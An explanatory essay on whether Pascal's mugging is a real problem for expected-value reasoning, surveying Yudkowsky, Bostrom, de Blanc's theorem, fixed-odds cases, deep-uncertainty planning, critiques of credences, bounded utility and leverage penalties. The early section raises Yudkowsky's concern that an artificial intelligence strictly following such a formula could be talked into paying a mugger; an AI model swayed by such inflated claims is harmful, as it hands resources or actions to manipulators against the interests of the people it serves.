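# Is Pascal's mugging a genuine problem, or only a problem for agents who rely on expected value alone?

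## The mugger's offer and the rule it exploits

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. A stranger with no weapon asks for a small sum and claims that refusing will lead to a vast harm, or that paying will lead to a vast benefit. The claim is almost certainly false. But an agent who multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability may still calculate that paying is better, because the stranger can claim stakes as large as the calculation requires. Most people feel sure that one should not pay, but it is much harder to say what is wrong with the calculation, or whether an agent who chooses by a different rule does any better.

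Suppose a driver can pay $2 for parking or risk a $60 fine. She thinks there is a 1-in-20 chance that an inspector will come by. That probability is her *credence* in the claim, a measure of how strongly she believes it. To find the *expected value* of an option, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Risking the fine has an expected loss of $60 × 1/20 = $3, while paying has a certain loss of $2. So she pays, even though she thinks there is a 19-in-20 chance that no inspector will come.

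Dollars are only a stand-in here for how good or bad an outcome is. If the fine would leave her short for the rent, losing $60 may be far more than thirty times as bad as losing $2. *Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the purpose of choice, so it can reflect that difference. Utility is bounded if no outcome can exceed some fixed level, and unbounded otherwise. When the values in the sum are utilities, many writers call the result "expected utility", but the calculation is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends is to maximise expected utility, and infinite or unbounded value is one of four major challenges to that theory.

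### The threat and the offer

Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. The stranger says that unless he is paid, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

The four arrows in the mugger's figure are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Even with three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many levels high, and it has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

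Yudkowsky chose such numbers because they are huge but very short to describe. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, ties the probability of a hypothesis to the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and each extra bit halves the probability. A world with magic powers needs a long program, so its probability is tiny, but not nearly tiny enough to offset 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky observed that if 3^^^^3 were multiplied by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible is long and then a 1, the result would still be pretty much 3^^^^3. Adding a fifth arrow would lengthen the program by a few bits, which would cut the probability by a modest factor but make the number of victims vastly larger. Yudkowsky was concerned about an artificial intelligence built to follow such a formula strictly, without the human instinct to laugh the mugger off. He had no solution,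 and said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

The best-known version of the mugging is in Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet and promises to return the next day with double its value. He then raises the offer to ten times its value, or 100 livres. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly refuses again, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

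So far, Pascal's doubt has been enough to justify refusing. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of utility. He asks for Pascal's credence that he has these powers and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. He names the reward only after Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion.

The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal; call that 1 unit. Pascal counts every further happy day as equally good, without limit, and he has no aversion to risk and no preference for sooner over later. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

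10⁻¹⁶ (credence) × 10¹⁸ (happy days) = 100 units, against a wallet worth 1.

Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Before he does so, he wonders whether he is confused about infinity. The historical Pascal had argued that one should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, and the usual reply is that many possible gods could offer infinite rewards, so the sums cancel. The mugger assures him that everything on offer is finite. Yudkowsky had pointed out that with finite numbers, rival possibilities must cancel exactly, or even a tiny difference will settle the choice.

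### Why doubt alone does not help

Naming a lower credence would not have helped Pascal, because the mugger could have promised more. Had Pascal said 10⁻²⁵, a promise of 10²⁷ days would have produced the same 100 units. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares the exchange to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first in such a game, as Pascal did by naming his credence before the mugger named the reward.

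A better reply is that Pascal should trust the mugger less as the promised reward grows, which is how *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* summarizes Baumann's position. Pascal did this with the 20,000 livres. If p(x) is his credence that the mugger will deliver x happy days, paying is worth p(x) × x, so he is safe only if that product stays below 1 for every x. If his credence falls more slowly than the reward grows, he is still open to some large enough promise.

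Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue from this point. Their Pascal lets his credence depend on the size of the promise, so his credence in a promise of x happy days is 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). Under this formula, no single promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a happy day. He does not yet know which promise he will get, so he assumes that the chance of a promise of x days is 1 in 2ˣ. The expected value of the offer is then about a billionth of a happy day, and he keeps his wallet.

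The mugger's Boss then arrives and says that whenever the mugger would promise x days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. The number of colleagues offsets the 1-in-2ˣ chance, leaving an endless series in which each term, once x is large, adds nearly a millionth of a day. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues is crazy and gives it one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum still grows without limit after he multiplies it by that probability.

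He can escape with a steeper formula, one with 2ˣ in the denominator, and as mathematics this works. The mugger asks why he did not use it in the first place. Pascal has no answer except that he wants to keep his wallet. By the end he sees four ways to respond, all of them bad. If he names a lowest credence, the mugger outbids it. If his credences fall in step with the rewards, the Boss can make the sum diverge. He can keep replacing his formula with a steeper one whenever a new accomplice appears, which is ad hoc. Or he can refuse to give probabilities, and then he owes some account of why he gives them for anything else. (Hiller and Hasan go on to propose an escape that keeps expected value; it relies on more than doubt.)

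It seems to me that the ad hoc option is the one worth pressing, were it not that it needs a reason Pascal lacks.

If an agent had good grounds, before meeting any mugger, for credences that fall faster than rewards can grow, the mugger's offer would pose no problem for them.

### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that acts on an unknown environment and whose utility depends on what the environment returns. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the data so far. Each has a positive probability, and a computer could calculate a positive lower bound for it. Probabilities based on program length meet this condition. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge (the sums settle on a definite number) if and only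 if the utility function is bounded.

The proof makes Yudkowsky's observation about short descriptions exact. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. No computer program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n. The agent's probabilities have a computable lower bound that shrinks further down the list, so B(n) exceeds 1 divided by that bound infinitely often. With unbounded utility, each time this happens there is a hypothesis whose utility is at least 1 divided by its probability, so its probability times its utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot converge.

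*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. Experience does not eliminate the hypotheses that cause the problem, because a hypothesis that has fitted every observation so far is at least as probable as it was at the start.

The theorem shows that the problem arises even without a mugger, because the agent's own hypotheses already include the ones that leave the expected utility sum undefined. Neither paying nor keeping the wallet has a defined expected utility, so it does not follow that the agent should pay. The rule cannot rank the two options at all, which is arguably worse than ranking them badly. But the theorem covers only agents who give some probability to every computable hypothesis. Bostrom's Pascal considers one hypothesis and one finite payoff, so his sum is well defined, and it favours paying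 the mugger.

De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid the problem, including a smaller set of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function, and suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest. Many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational, according to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). Others keep unbounded utilities and look for ways to rank the troublesome gambles without assigning them numerical expected values.

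### Threats, offers and fixed odds

Yudkowsky's case is the *threat version* of the problem and Bostrom's is the *offer version*. The *fixed-odds version* replaces the mugger and the doubtful promise with a gamble whose odds and payoff are stipulated.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of one percent, so it multiplies the expected value by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night. The case does not depend on any doubt about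 the devil's honesty. Beckstead and Thomas note that one can build the same sort of case with years of suffering instead.

The versions need to be separated because many replies depend on details that only some versions share. One reply to the threat is that people who pay will attract more threats. That is a good reason to be known as someone who does not pay, but it works less well against the offer. In Russell's (2022) sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend warns Pascal that a whole gang is preying on people like him, and Pascal is delighted because he expects even more utility. The reply also doesn't apply to a gamble with fixed odds, where refusing deters no one.

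Another reply, from Hiller and Hasan, is that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is itself evidence against his testimony. This seems right about muggers, and it applies to threats as well as offers. It doesn't apply to the devil's tickets, where the probabilities are given.

*Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers that Kaczmarek stipulates have equal expected value. In *Mugger*, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children, and for the same pocket change she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and play the warlord's game, and he suspects that many people would do the same. If so, the improbability of success cannot be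 the only thing that repels them about the mugger's offer. Someone who refuses the mugger because they dismiss magic still needs to decide whether to accept the warlord's offer. Kaczmarek concedes that the warlord might also be lying, so *Moonshot* is not a pure fixed-odds case, but its long odds come mainly from the weather.

A reply that works only against speakers whose word is in doubt may be enough to answer a mugger. It does not vindicate the rule Pascal was following, because someone who follows that rule should still take the devil's fifty-thousandth ticket.

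### What makes a choice right, and how to reach one

A *criterion* is an account of what makes a choice right, while a *procedure* is a method for making choices, which can be a good method without being a criterion. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Critics had objected that people run into difficulties and paradoxes when they try to apply this view case by case. Bales replied that such difficulties count against the view as a procedure, not as a criterion.

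Pascal could likewise hold that expected value is the correct criterion and still adopt a policy of never dealing with strangers in alleys, because he is bad at estimating tiny probabilities. In one of Russell's models, Pascal's estimates tend to miss by a few orders of magnitude in either direction. If he has a credence of 10⁻¹² in a mugger's honesty, he should plan to treat it as 225 times too high. He will then turn down an offer that seems to return a hundred times the value of his wallet, but accept one that seems to return a thousand times its value. Wider errors call for a larger correction, but the correction is always finite, so he will still accept some offers.

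Pascal's policy may keep his wallet safe on most nights without showing that he was right to refuse. Any other way of deciding also leaves open what made the refusal correct if it is only a procedure, and if it is a criterion of correct choice, it has to handle the devil's tickets as well as the mugger. The remaining questions are whether an agent who maximises expected value really has to pay, given the credences and utilities the agent ought to have, and if so, whether agents who follow other rules have to pay too.

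## The view that the puzzle comes from using only one decision tool

Sam Hilton, a policy adviser who has worked at the UK Treasury, wrote *How to think about an uncertain future* under the name weeatquince (2020). Hilton called the mugging a "non-problem" that troubles only people whose sole decision tool is an expected value calculation.

He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and especially for the longtermists among them, who give great weight to the distant future. He thought expected value calculations had served the movement well when it was comparing health charities, but that it had then kept using them for questions with far less evidence, without asking whether they were still the right tool.

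### Planning without forecasts

Hilton's main evidence is what other professions do. In the late 1980s RAND, an American research organisation, and the US military began to study how computers could improve decisions under high uncertainty. When they realised that more computing power would not let them predict the future, they turned to decision methods that do not require a prediction. In assumption-based planning, analysts list the assumptions an organisation's plan depends on and ask how badly the plan would suffer if each one failed. In exploratory modelling, they run a model under many different assumptions to see what outcome each set produces, rather than to find the most likely outcome. In scenario planning, they describe several possible futures and look for a plan that would work in all of them.

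The field that grew out of this work deals with *deep uncertainty*, where analysts cannot settle on a model, on probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. According to Hilton, its practitioners consider predicting probabilities unnecessary. They see little point in building separate models to predict how options X, Y and Z will turn out when they could use one model to search for the option they would regret least across many futures.

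Hilton gives a similar account of risk managers in industry. The traditional method is to list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and deal first with those that score highest. But estimates of how likely rare events are can be wrong by orders of magnitude, and committees waste time arguing about them. A 1992 report on nuclear power stations recommended giving less weight to likelihood when a risk has a high impact and a low probability. Since the 2008 financial crisis, Hilton writes, managers following best practice have mostly stopped using likelihoods. They assume that any risk on the list could happen, and compare how bad each would be and how vulnerable the firm is to it.

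Hilton warns that he is not a historian, and readers of the post questioned the lesson he drew. One suspected that planners had stopped making forecasts to avoid being accused of overconfidence, and that the theory came afterwards. Another pointed to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasters beat analysts from the US military and intelligence services in head-to-head contests. A third asked for evidence that the US military manages risk well. Hilton replied that he had no historical evidence that the methods had worked well for the military. He thought the theoretical case for them was strong and had a good impression of the people who use them, but he called all this "pretty weak evidence".

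So large organisations can evidently plan without putting a probability on every outcome. Whether they plan better that way is much less clear.

### The experts who saw no problem

Hilton repeatedly tried to explain Pascal's mugging to experts in deep uncertainty, but they did not seem to understand what the problem was. He first thought he was explaining it badly. After reading more, he decided there was no problem to understand. Someone with several ways of deciding can treat the expected value calculation as one input among others and does not have to act on it.

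The experts may have seen no problem for other reasons. The mugger in Hilton's post threatens infinite suffering, whereas Bostrom's mugger kept everything finite, and a practical person may reasonably suspect a trick with infinity. The experts may also never have faced stakes of the relevant size. In a follow-up post, *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021), Hilton reports that governments and businesses rarely set targets more than about 30 years ahead. Planners who stop there never have to compare a wallet with 10¹⁸ happy days. The experts' reaction therefore doesn't settle whether their methods solve the problem or have just never been applied to it.

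Two of Hilton's supporting reasons don't depend on the experts. He thinks people decide better when they use more tools, and more varied ones. Someone choosing a project can consult their intuition, friends and specialists, calculate an expected value, make the best case against each option and go through a checklist. If most of these support one option and the calculation supports another, the mistake is probably in the calculation. In Pascal's case, almost every tool except the calculation supports keeping the wallet.

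He also thinks that expected value calculations give a false impression of precision, which can lead people to invest too heavily in an option whose merits are very uncertain. Pascal, for example, could hardly tell his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ apart from one of 10⁻²⁰. Yet the lower figure would cut the expected value of the promise from 100 times the value of the wallet to a hundredth of it, and so reverse the decision. This is a good reason to distrust the number, but not yet a reason to refuse, because the right figure could as easily be higher than 10⁻¹⁶ as lower, and the mugger can always promise more.

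Hilton approaches the mugging through another puzzle, *cluelessness*, which is that the long-run effects of almost any act are so uncertain that one cannot tell whether it was right. For example, a conversation that delays a friend by five minutes may change whom the friend marries, and so who is alive centuries later. Hilton says that *Heuristics for clueless agents*, a paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, concludes that no solution based on calculating expected values will work. He goes further and says that the puzzle disappears once people remember that they have other ways to decide, and he expects the same of Pascal's mugging.

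But another tool can fill a gap for the clueless agent, whose calculation gives no usable answer, whereas Pascal's calculation gives a clear answer, and he would need a reason to let another tool overrule it.

### True expected value and calculated expected value

Hilton distinguishes expected value itself from expected value calculations as a way of making decisions. In the terms used earlier, he rejects the calculations as a procedure for highly uncertain cases and leaves the criterion open. He says in a footnote that he has no view on whether maximising "true expected value" is the ideal aim of every decision, and that he is not sure how useful it would be to have one.

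This makes Hilton's position easier to defend, but it also limits what he can say about the mugger. Suppose that maximising true expected value is the right criterion. If the credence Pascal ought to have still makes the offer worth more than his wallet, the other tools have led him to the wrong choice, however sensible they are in general. If that credence makes the offer worth less than the wallet, he is right to refuse because of the expected value, and the other tools only helped him see this. Hilton could instead say that some other criterion is correct, but he would then need to say which.

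One reader of the post proposed a defence of robust methods that fits this picture. With unlimited time to think, you would arrive at a full model and a set of credences. In practice you can write down only a much simpler model, and an option may score best in it because of the simplification. An option that does acceptably under many simple models may be closer to the one that would score best in the full model. This seems a good argument for using robust methods as procedures, and it would explain why engineers build a bridge to hold many times the load they expect. But the defence measures success by expected value under the full model, so it doesn't resolve the case where paying the mugger has the highest expected value under that model.

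Hilton himself remarks in the comments that every decision tool contains probabilities, openly or not. A scenario planner, for example, implicitly treats all the chosen scenarios as reasonably likely, perhaps equally likely. If that is right, a planner who leaves out the mugger's story has already judged its probability.

### Pay, repair the calculation or do something else

Another reader asked Hilton which tool would resolve the mugging. The reader thought some of the tools strengthen the case for paying, because a plan that has to work in every scenario that cannot be ruled out also has to work if the mugger is telling the truth. Hilton replied that there are basically three options.

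The first option is to accept the conclusion and pay. Hilton thinks nobody does this in practice. He doubts that anyone in the movement would pay if he emailed them all claiming to be an evil wizard who would cause infinite suffering unless they sent him $100. He is surely right, but the puzzle starts from the fact that people refuse. The reader answered that everyone could be mistaken, because human brains did not evolve to handle such tiny probabilities and enormous harms.

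The second option is to repair the calculation so that it no longer favours the mugger. Hilton includes here two of the reader's suggestions, rounding very small probabilities down to zero and treating very large harms as practically impossible. He expects such repairs to be very difficult, but thinks it might work to heavily discount options that are both highly uncertain and apparently very valuable. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to pick one they have overestimated, an effect known as the *optimiser's curse*.

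The third, which Hilton favours, is to decide without relying on expected value. He thinks an appeal to common sense could work, where you reject any line of reasoning that would have you give everything you own to anyone who makes a big enough threat, even if you cannot find the error. He admits that this is "a bit of a dissatisfying answer", because it leaves unclear how absurd a conclusion has to be before you may reject it outright.

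More damagingly, Hilton admits that most of the approaches to deep uncertainty he had recommended seem hard to apply to this problem. Assumption-based planning would mean writing out all one's assumptions and looking for flaws, and he is not sure where that would lead. He has more hope for flexible risk planning, because the more uncertain a danger is, the less likely it is to take the exact form anyone has described. It may therefore be better to invest in general protection against evil wizards than to pay this one. The reader replied that people who would pay already agree that the mugger's story is very unlikely. Hilton's suggestion may still be good advice about where to spend the money, but it relies on comparing what the money would achieve in each place, which is close to what the expected value calculation was meant to do.

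Hilton worried that he had made his scheme work only by defining the third option as "everything else". If paying is unacceptable and no repair succeeds, the answer must lie elsewhere, but that doesn't mean anyone has found it. He also acknowledged that all three options might fail.

About a year after the post, Hilton wrote that his views had probably changed somewhat, and the follow-up is milder. In it, he includes forecasts and expected value calculations among the planner's tools, and says that a simple calculation may be enough when the stakes are low or the forecasts are good. He no longer claims that cluelessness vanishes. He now equates it with deep uncertainty, says that the robust methods offer a way to manage it "for practical purposes", and invites philosophers to examine how well they work and what justifies them. He also lists the possibility that he is wrong and that practitioners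 use forecasts too little.

The body of the follow-up does not mention Pascal's mugging, but it discusses a related worry that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill raise about their own case for longtermism. They worry that expected value may be too "fanatical", that is, too willing to pursue tiny chances of vast value. Hilton proposes testing their conclusion with other methods and says the result could determine whether their case succeeds. Proposing this research is much more cautious than claiming that the problem is not genuine.

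### Refusing to give a credence

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, think Pascal should not have given the mugger a number in the first place. Hilton, by contrast, would let Pascal do the calculation and then consult other tools.

Their target was an example from Greaves and MacAskill, in which a philanthropist called Shivani has $10,000 to give. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, she will save about three lives. Alternatively, suppose that $1 billion of grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence by 0.001 percent, and that a quadrillion people are still to come. Her $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the billion:

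10⁻⁵ (her share) × 10⁻⁵ (fall in probability) × 10¹⁵ (future people) = 100,000 lives.

Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, objects that these two results are not comparable, because the figure of three lives comes from careful measurement and the 100,000 comes from assumed numbers. Although the formula is the same, the probabilities behind the second figure represent ignorance rather than knowledge. Chugg, in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, adds that there is no way to tell whether a credence of 5 percent in such a claim is better than one of 10⁻¹⁹ percent. A sceptic gains nothing by choosing the smaller figure, because the other side can assume more future people. Chugg calls this a game of "who has the bigger number". Baumann made the same comparison about Pascal and the mugger.

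As Hiller and Hasan noted, anyone who refuses to give a probability here has to explain why they give them elsewhere. Masrani does so in *A response to the EA forum*, arguing that probability is a tool and that people assign 1/6 to each face of a die because it is useful to do so. If the die were dropped in sand, they might assign something else. Anyone who applies the tool to a new subject has to defend their assumptions with data or a physical theory. By this standard, the driver in the parking example can have a credence about the inspector because she could count how often inspectors come, but Pascal has no comparable evidence when he meets an Operator of the Seventh Dimension.

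Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* lists Pascal's mugging among many paradoxes that he thinks disappear on this view. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who took a paradox as a sign that one was asking the wrong question. For important decisions, Masrani recommends what Popper's followers call *critical rationalism*, which means thinking up options, criticizing them as much as possible, and continuing to look for new ones. He points out that criticism is not arbitrary. For example, if you tell your family that you have started drinking and driving, they will push you towards a better decision.

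Discussion may be the best way to find the reason for refusing the mugger, but it is not itself that reason. Pascal's family would no doubt also have steered him away from the alley, but they would have had to tell him what was wrong with the argument, and he had already looked for a flaw and found none.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational agent has credences that obey the laws of probability and revises them as evidence comes in. Elliott Thornley, whose reply Masrani quotes, argues that unless we assign probabilities to claims about the world, we are open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In Masrani's illustration, someone has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.9 in its denial. They will pay 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true and another 90 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, so they spend $1.80 and get back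 $1. Thornley adds that without probabilities we are open to *accuracy domination*, meaning that some other set of credences would be closer to the truth however things turned out.

Masrani answers that these arguments start from an agent who already has a number for every belief. Cox's theorem, which Bayesians often cite to show that rational degrees of belief must behave like probabilities, also starts from the premise that a degree of belief is a single real number. Masrani calls this the credence assumption and declines to make it. He seems to be right about the Dutch book argument. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes it as an attempt to establish a norm for credences. Such a norm governs how a person's credences must fit together, and someone who has no credences and turns down the bets loses nothing.

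He also argues that a duty to have a credence in everything would be self-defeating. The *Pasadena game* has no expected value, because its possible wins and losses form an infinite series whose sum depends on the order in which they are added. Anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to playing it after ordering a pizza can no longer give ordering the pizza an expected value. De Blanc's theorem points to a similar breakdown. Both results are reasons not to combine some credence in everything with unbounded payoffs, and a Bayesian could respond by rejecting unbounded payoffs.

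The Bayesians have a better reply than the one about bookmakers, which is that Pascal must either keep the wallet or hand it over, whether or not he names a credence. If he keeps it, he treats the mugger's story as not worth 10 livres. He will sometimes have to act on other claims without data, such as a warning about a danger nobody has met before, so he needs a way to tell which to ignore. One of Chugg's readers made the related point that although it is easy to lie with numbers, it is even easier to lie without them, and suggested judging people's credences by their record of past predictions. The reader conceded that such checks become fairly meaningless for very small probabilities, certainly by 10⁻¹⁹ and possibly from as high as one in a thousand. Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is well within that range, so on this point Masrani and Chugg have a strong case against the mugger.

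They cannot object that the numbers behind the devil's tickets are made up. The 0.999 in each swap is the chance of drawing a white ball from an urn that holds 999 white balls and one black one. Masrani accepts such probabilities, and multiplying them gives the chance that the fifty-thousandth ticket will work. He could still refuse to multiply that chance by the number of years on the ticket, since he regards expected value, too, as only a tool.

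## The view that expected value, properly applied, refuses the mugger

Some people who rely on expected value also think Pascal should have kept his wallet. In their view, the rule is sound but Pascal put the wrong numbers into it. They argue either that 10¹⁸ happy days are not worth 10¹⁸ times as much as one, or that a promise of that size deserves far less credence than one in 10 quadrillion. If they are right, an agent can refuse the mugger using expected value alone.

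### A limit on utility

Suppose that, for Pascal, no outcome can be worth more than some fixed number of units, B. Paying the mugger then gains Pascal at most his credence times B, whatever the mugger promises. With a bound of 10¹⁵:

10⁻¹⁶ (credence) × 10¹⁵ (the most any reward can be worth) = 0.1 units, against a wallet worth 1.

Even if the mugger raises his promise to 3^^^^3 days, the expected utility is still no more than 0.1. No promise can make handing over the wallet worthwhile once the credence times the bound on utility is less than the wallet is worth.

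Such a bound need not change ordinary choices. If x happy days have a utility of x × B / (x + B), ten days are worth ten units to within one part in 100 trillion. A reward of 10¹⁵ days is worth half the bound, and 10¹⁸ days are worth 99.9 percent of it. To deal with threats, the agent also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. With both limits, every expected utility is finite, so the agent also avoids the undefined sums in de Blanc's theorem.

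The protection depends on how high the bound is. If Pascal's bound were 10²⁰, the promise of 10¹⁸ days would still be worth about 99 units to him, and he would pay. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay that ultimately rejects this repair, considers an agent with a bound of 20 billion and a mugger who wants 20. The mugger gets his money only if he persuades the agent that there is a better than one in a billion chance he will deliver.

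The essay objects that it is hard to say where the bound should be. An agent that cares only about its own pleasure might take its limit from its lifespan and physiology, but that limit would be wrong if someone extended its life. A "rational Gandhi" who wants to lessen the suffering of all mankind has no natural limit, because mankind may keep growing. If the bound is too high, a mugger can exploit the agent, and if it is too low, the agent may run out of things worth doing. With the formula above, the agent never reaches the bound, so more is always slightly better, but the gains near the bound become minute, which is one of several drawbacks of bounded value.

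A more basic difficulty is that the bound changes Pascal's preferences rather than correcting his reasoning. Someone who cares about the next happy day as much as the last has an unbounded utility function, and telling them how they would choose if they cared less does not help them. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, points out that if value means something like years of healthy life, an agent with bounded utility is not maximising expected value at all. The bound is therefore available to someone who maximises expected *utility* and whose concern for lives or happy days does level off. Someone who thinks that a quadrillion deaths are a thousand times as bad as a trillion cannot use it without giving up part of what they believe.

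### Credences that fall as the promise grows

If utility has no limit, the expected value of paying stays small only if Pascal's credence falls fast enough as the promised reward grows. Let N be the number of units promised, and suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a promise of a single unit will be kept. The table shows the expected value of paying if his credence falls from there at three different rates as N grows.

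| Units promised (N) | Credence falls as 1/√N | Credence falls as 1/N | Credence falls as 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁸ | 10 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻²¹ |

If Pascal's credence falls at the slowest rate, any promise above a million units is worth more than the wallet. If it falls at a rate of 1/N, the size of the promise makes no difference, so he can safely refuse any single offer. But Hiller and Hasan's Boss defeated this rate. The credence therefore has to fall faster than 1/N, and if Pascal is weighing every possible promise at once, it has to fall fast enough for the whole sum to converge.

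*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an agent whose credence falls faster than 1/N will treat the same deal differently depending on how the mugger divides it. The agent refuses to give $20 for one vast reward, but may give a penny 2,000 times for 2,000 smaller rewards that add up to the same total. This objection doesn't seem very damaging, because small promises are easier to believe than large ones, and an agent who gets nothing for the first hundred pennies will presumably stop paying.

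It is harder to say *why* credence should fall this fast. Part of the answer is that extravagant stories are complicated. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, remarks that Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ is too small to cause the intended problem, because he would happily assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁸ to a random person's having such powers. Even a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives may be too small. A story that takes more than 332 bits to specify has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a full account of the mugger's home universe, its laws and his motives could well take that many. But if he promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰), the story would need to be about 10¹⁰⁰ bits long to be improbable enough, and it is far shorter than that.

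The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason to refuse in 2007, in response to Yudkowsky's original threat. If one person can decide the fate of N others, nearly everyone in that world is one of the N. Before looking at any evidence about your own position, you should therefore give yourself only about a one in N chance of being the person in charge. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people deciding an event and up to ten such events deciding a person's fate, which gives a ceiling of 100/N on this probability. He calls the reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

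Hiller and Hasan's Pascal lacked this sort of reason. It isn't about wallets or muggers, and he could have accepted it before he entered the alley. It fits the threat to N people better than Bostrom's offer, in which Pascal himself gets all the happy days. But *Pascal's Muggle* also gives a more general version, which counts points in a network of causes instead of people. On that version, an evening that settles what happens on 10¹⁸ later days should be just as rare.

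### What the influence penalty does to evidence

Yudkowsky's main worry is that someone who applies the penalty could never learn that they were able to do a vast amount of good. In his story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and you refuse because the probability is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street scream because they can see it too, but you still refuse. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than any human brain can take in. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the same experience.

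A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute shows you some simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex of people, and what we do now affects whether those people ever exist. So you have to reject the equations too. This seems worse than distrusting a magician, because a principle about one's own importance now overrules ordinary physics.

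Evidence can overcome the penalty more easily when the numbers are smaller. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the penalty would make us start with odds of billions or trillions to one against humanity being able to do anything about global warming, because this would affect so many future people. But people can overcome such odds quite easily. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. The penalty then gives us a starting probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁸ of being among the few who decide the universe's future. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Odds of a trillion to one take about 40 bits.

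For the larger numbers, Yudkowsky offers a partial reply. Suppose that the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is not. Your credence then rises from 1/N to a billion times 1/N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected value of a billion lives for five dollars, so you pay. N cancels out, which leaves the expected value of the offer proportional to the strength of the evidence for it. Yudkowsky thinks this is sensible behaviour but an odd state of mind, because you hand over the money while almost certain that it will do no good.

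A similar oddity arises when the mugger offers no evidence. If your credence that he will save N lives is exactly 1/N, five dollars buys one expected life, which would be a bargain. In Yudkowsky's telling, you then haggle, offering a penny to save N/500 lives. You give that a probability of 500/N, so a penny also buys one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore adds the penalty for complicated stories to the penalty for influence. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits to specify, five dollars buys about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of an expected life. He expects the combined penalties to make the sums converge as well, but he called the proposal weak and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

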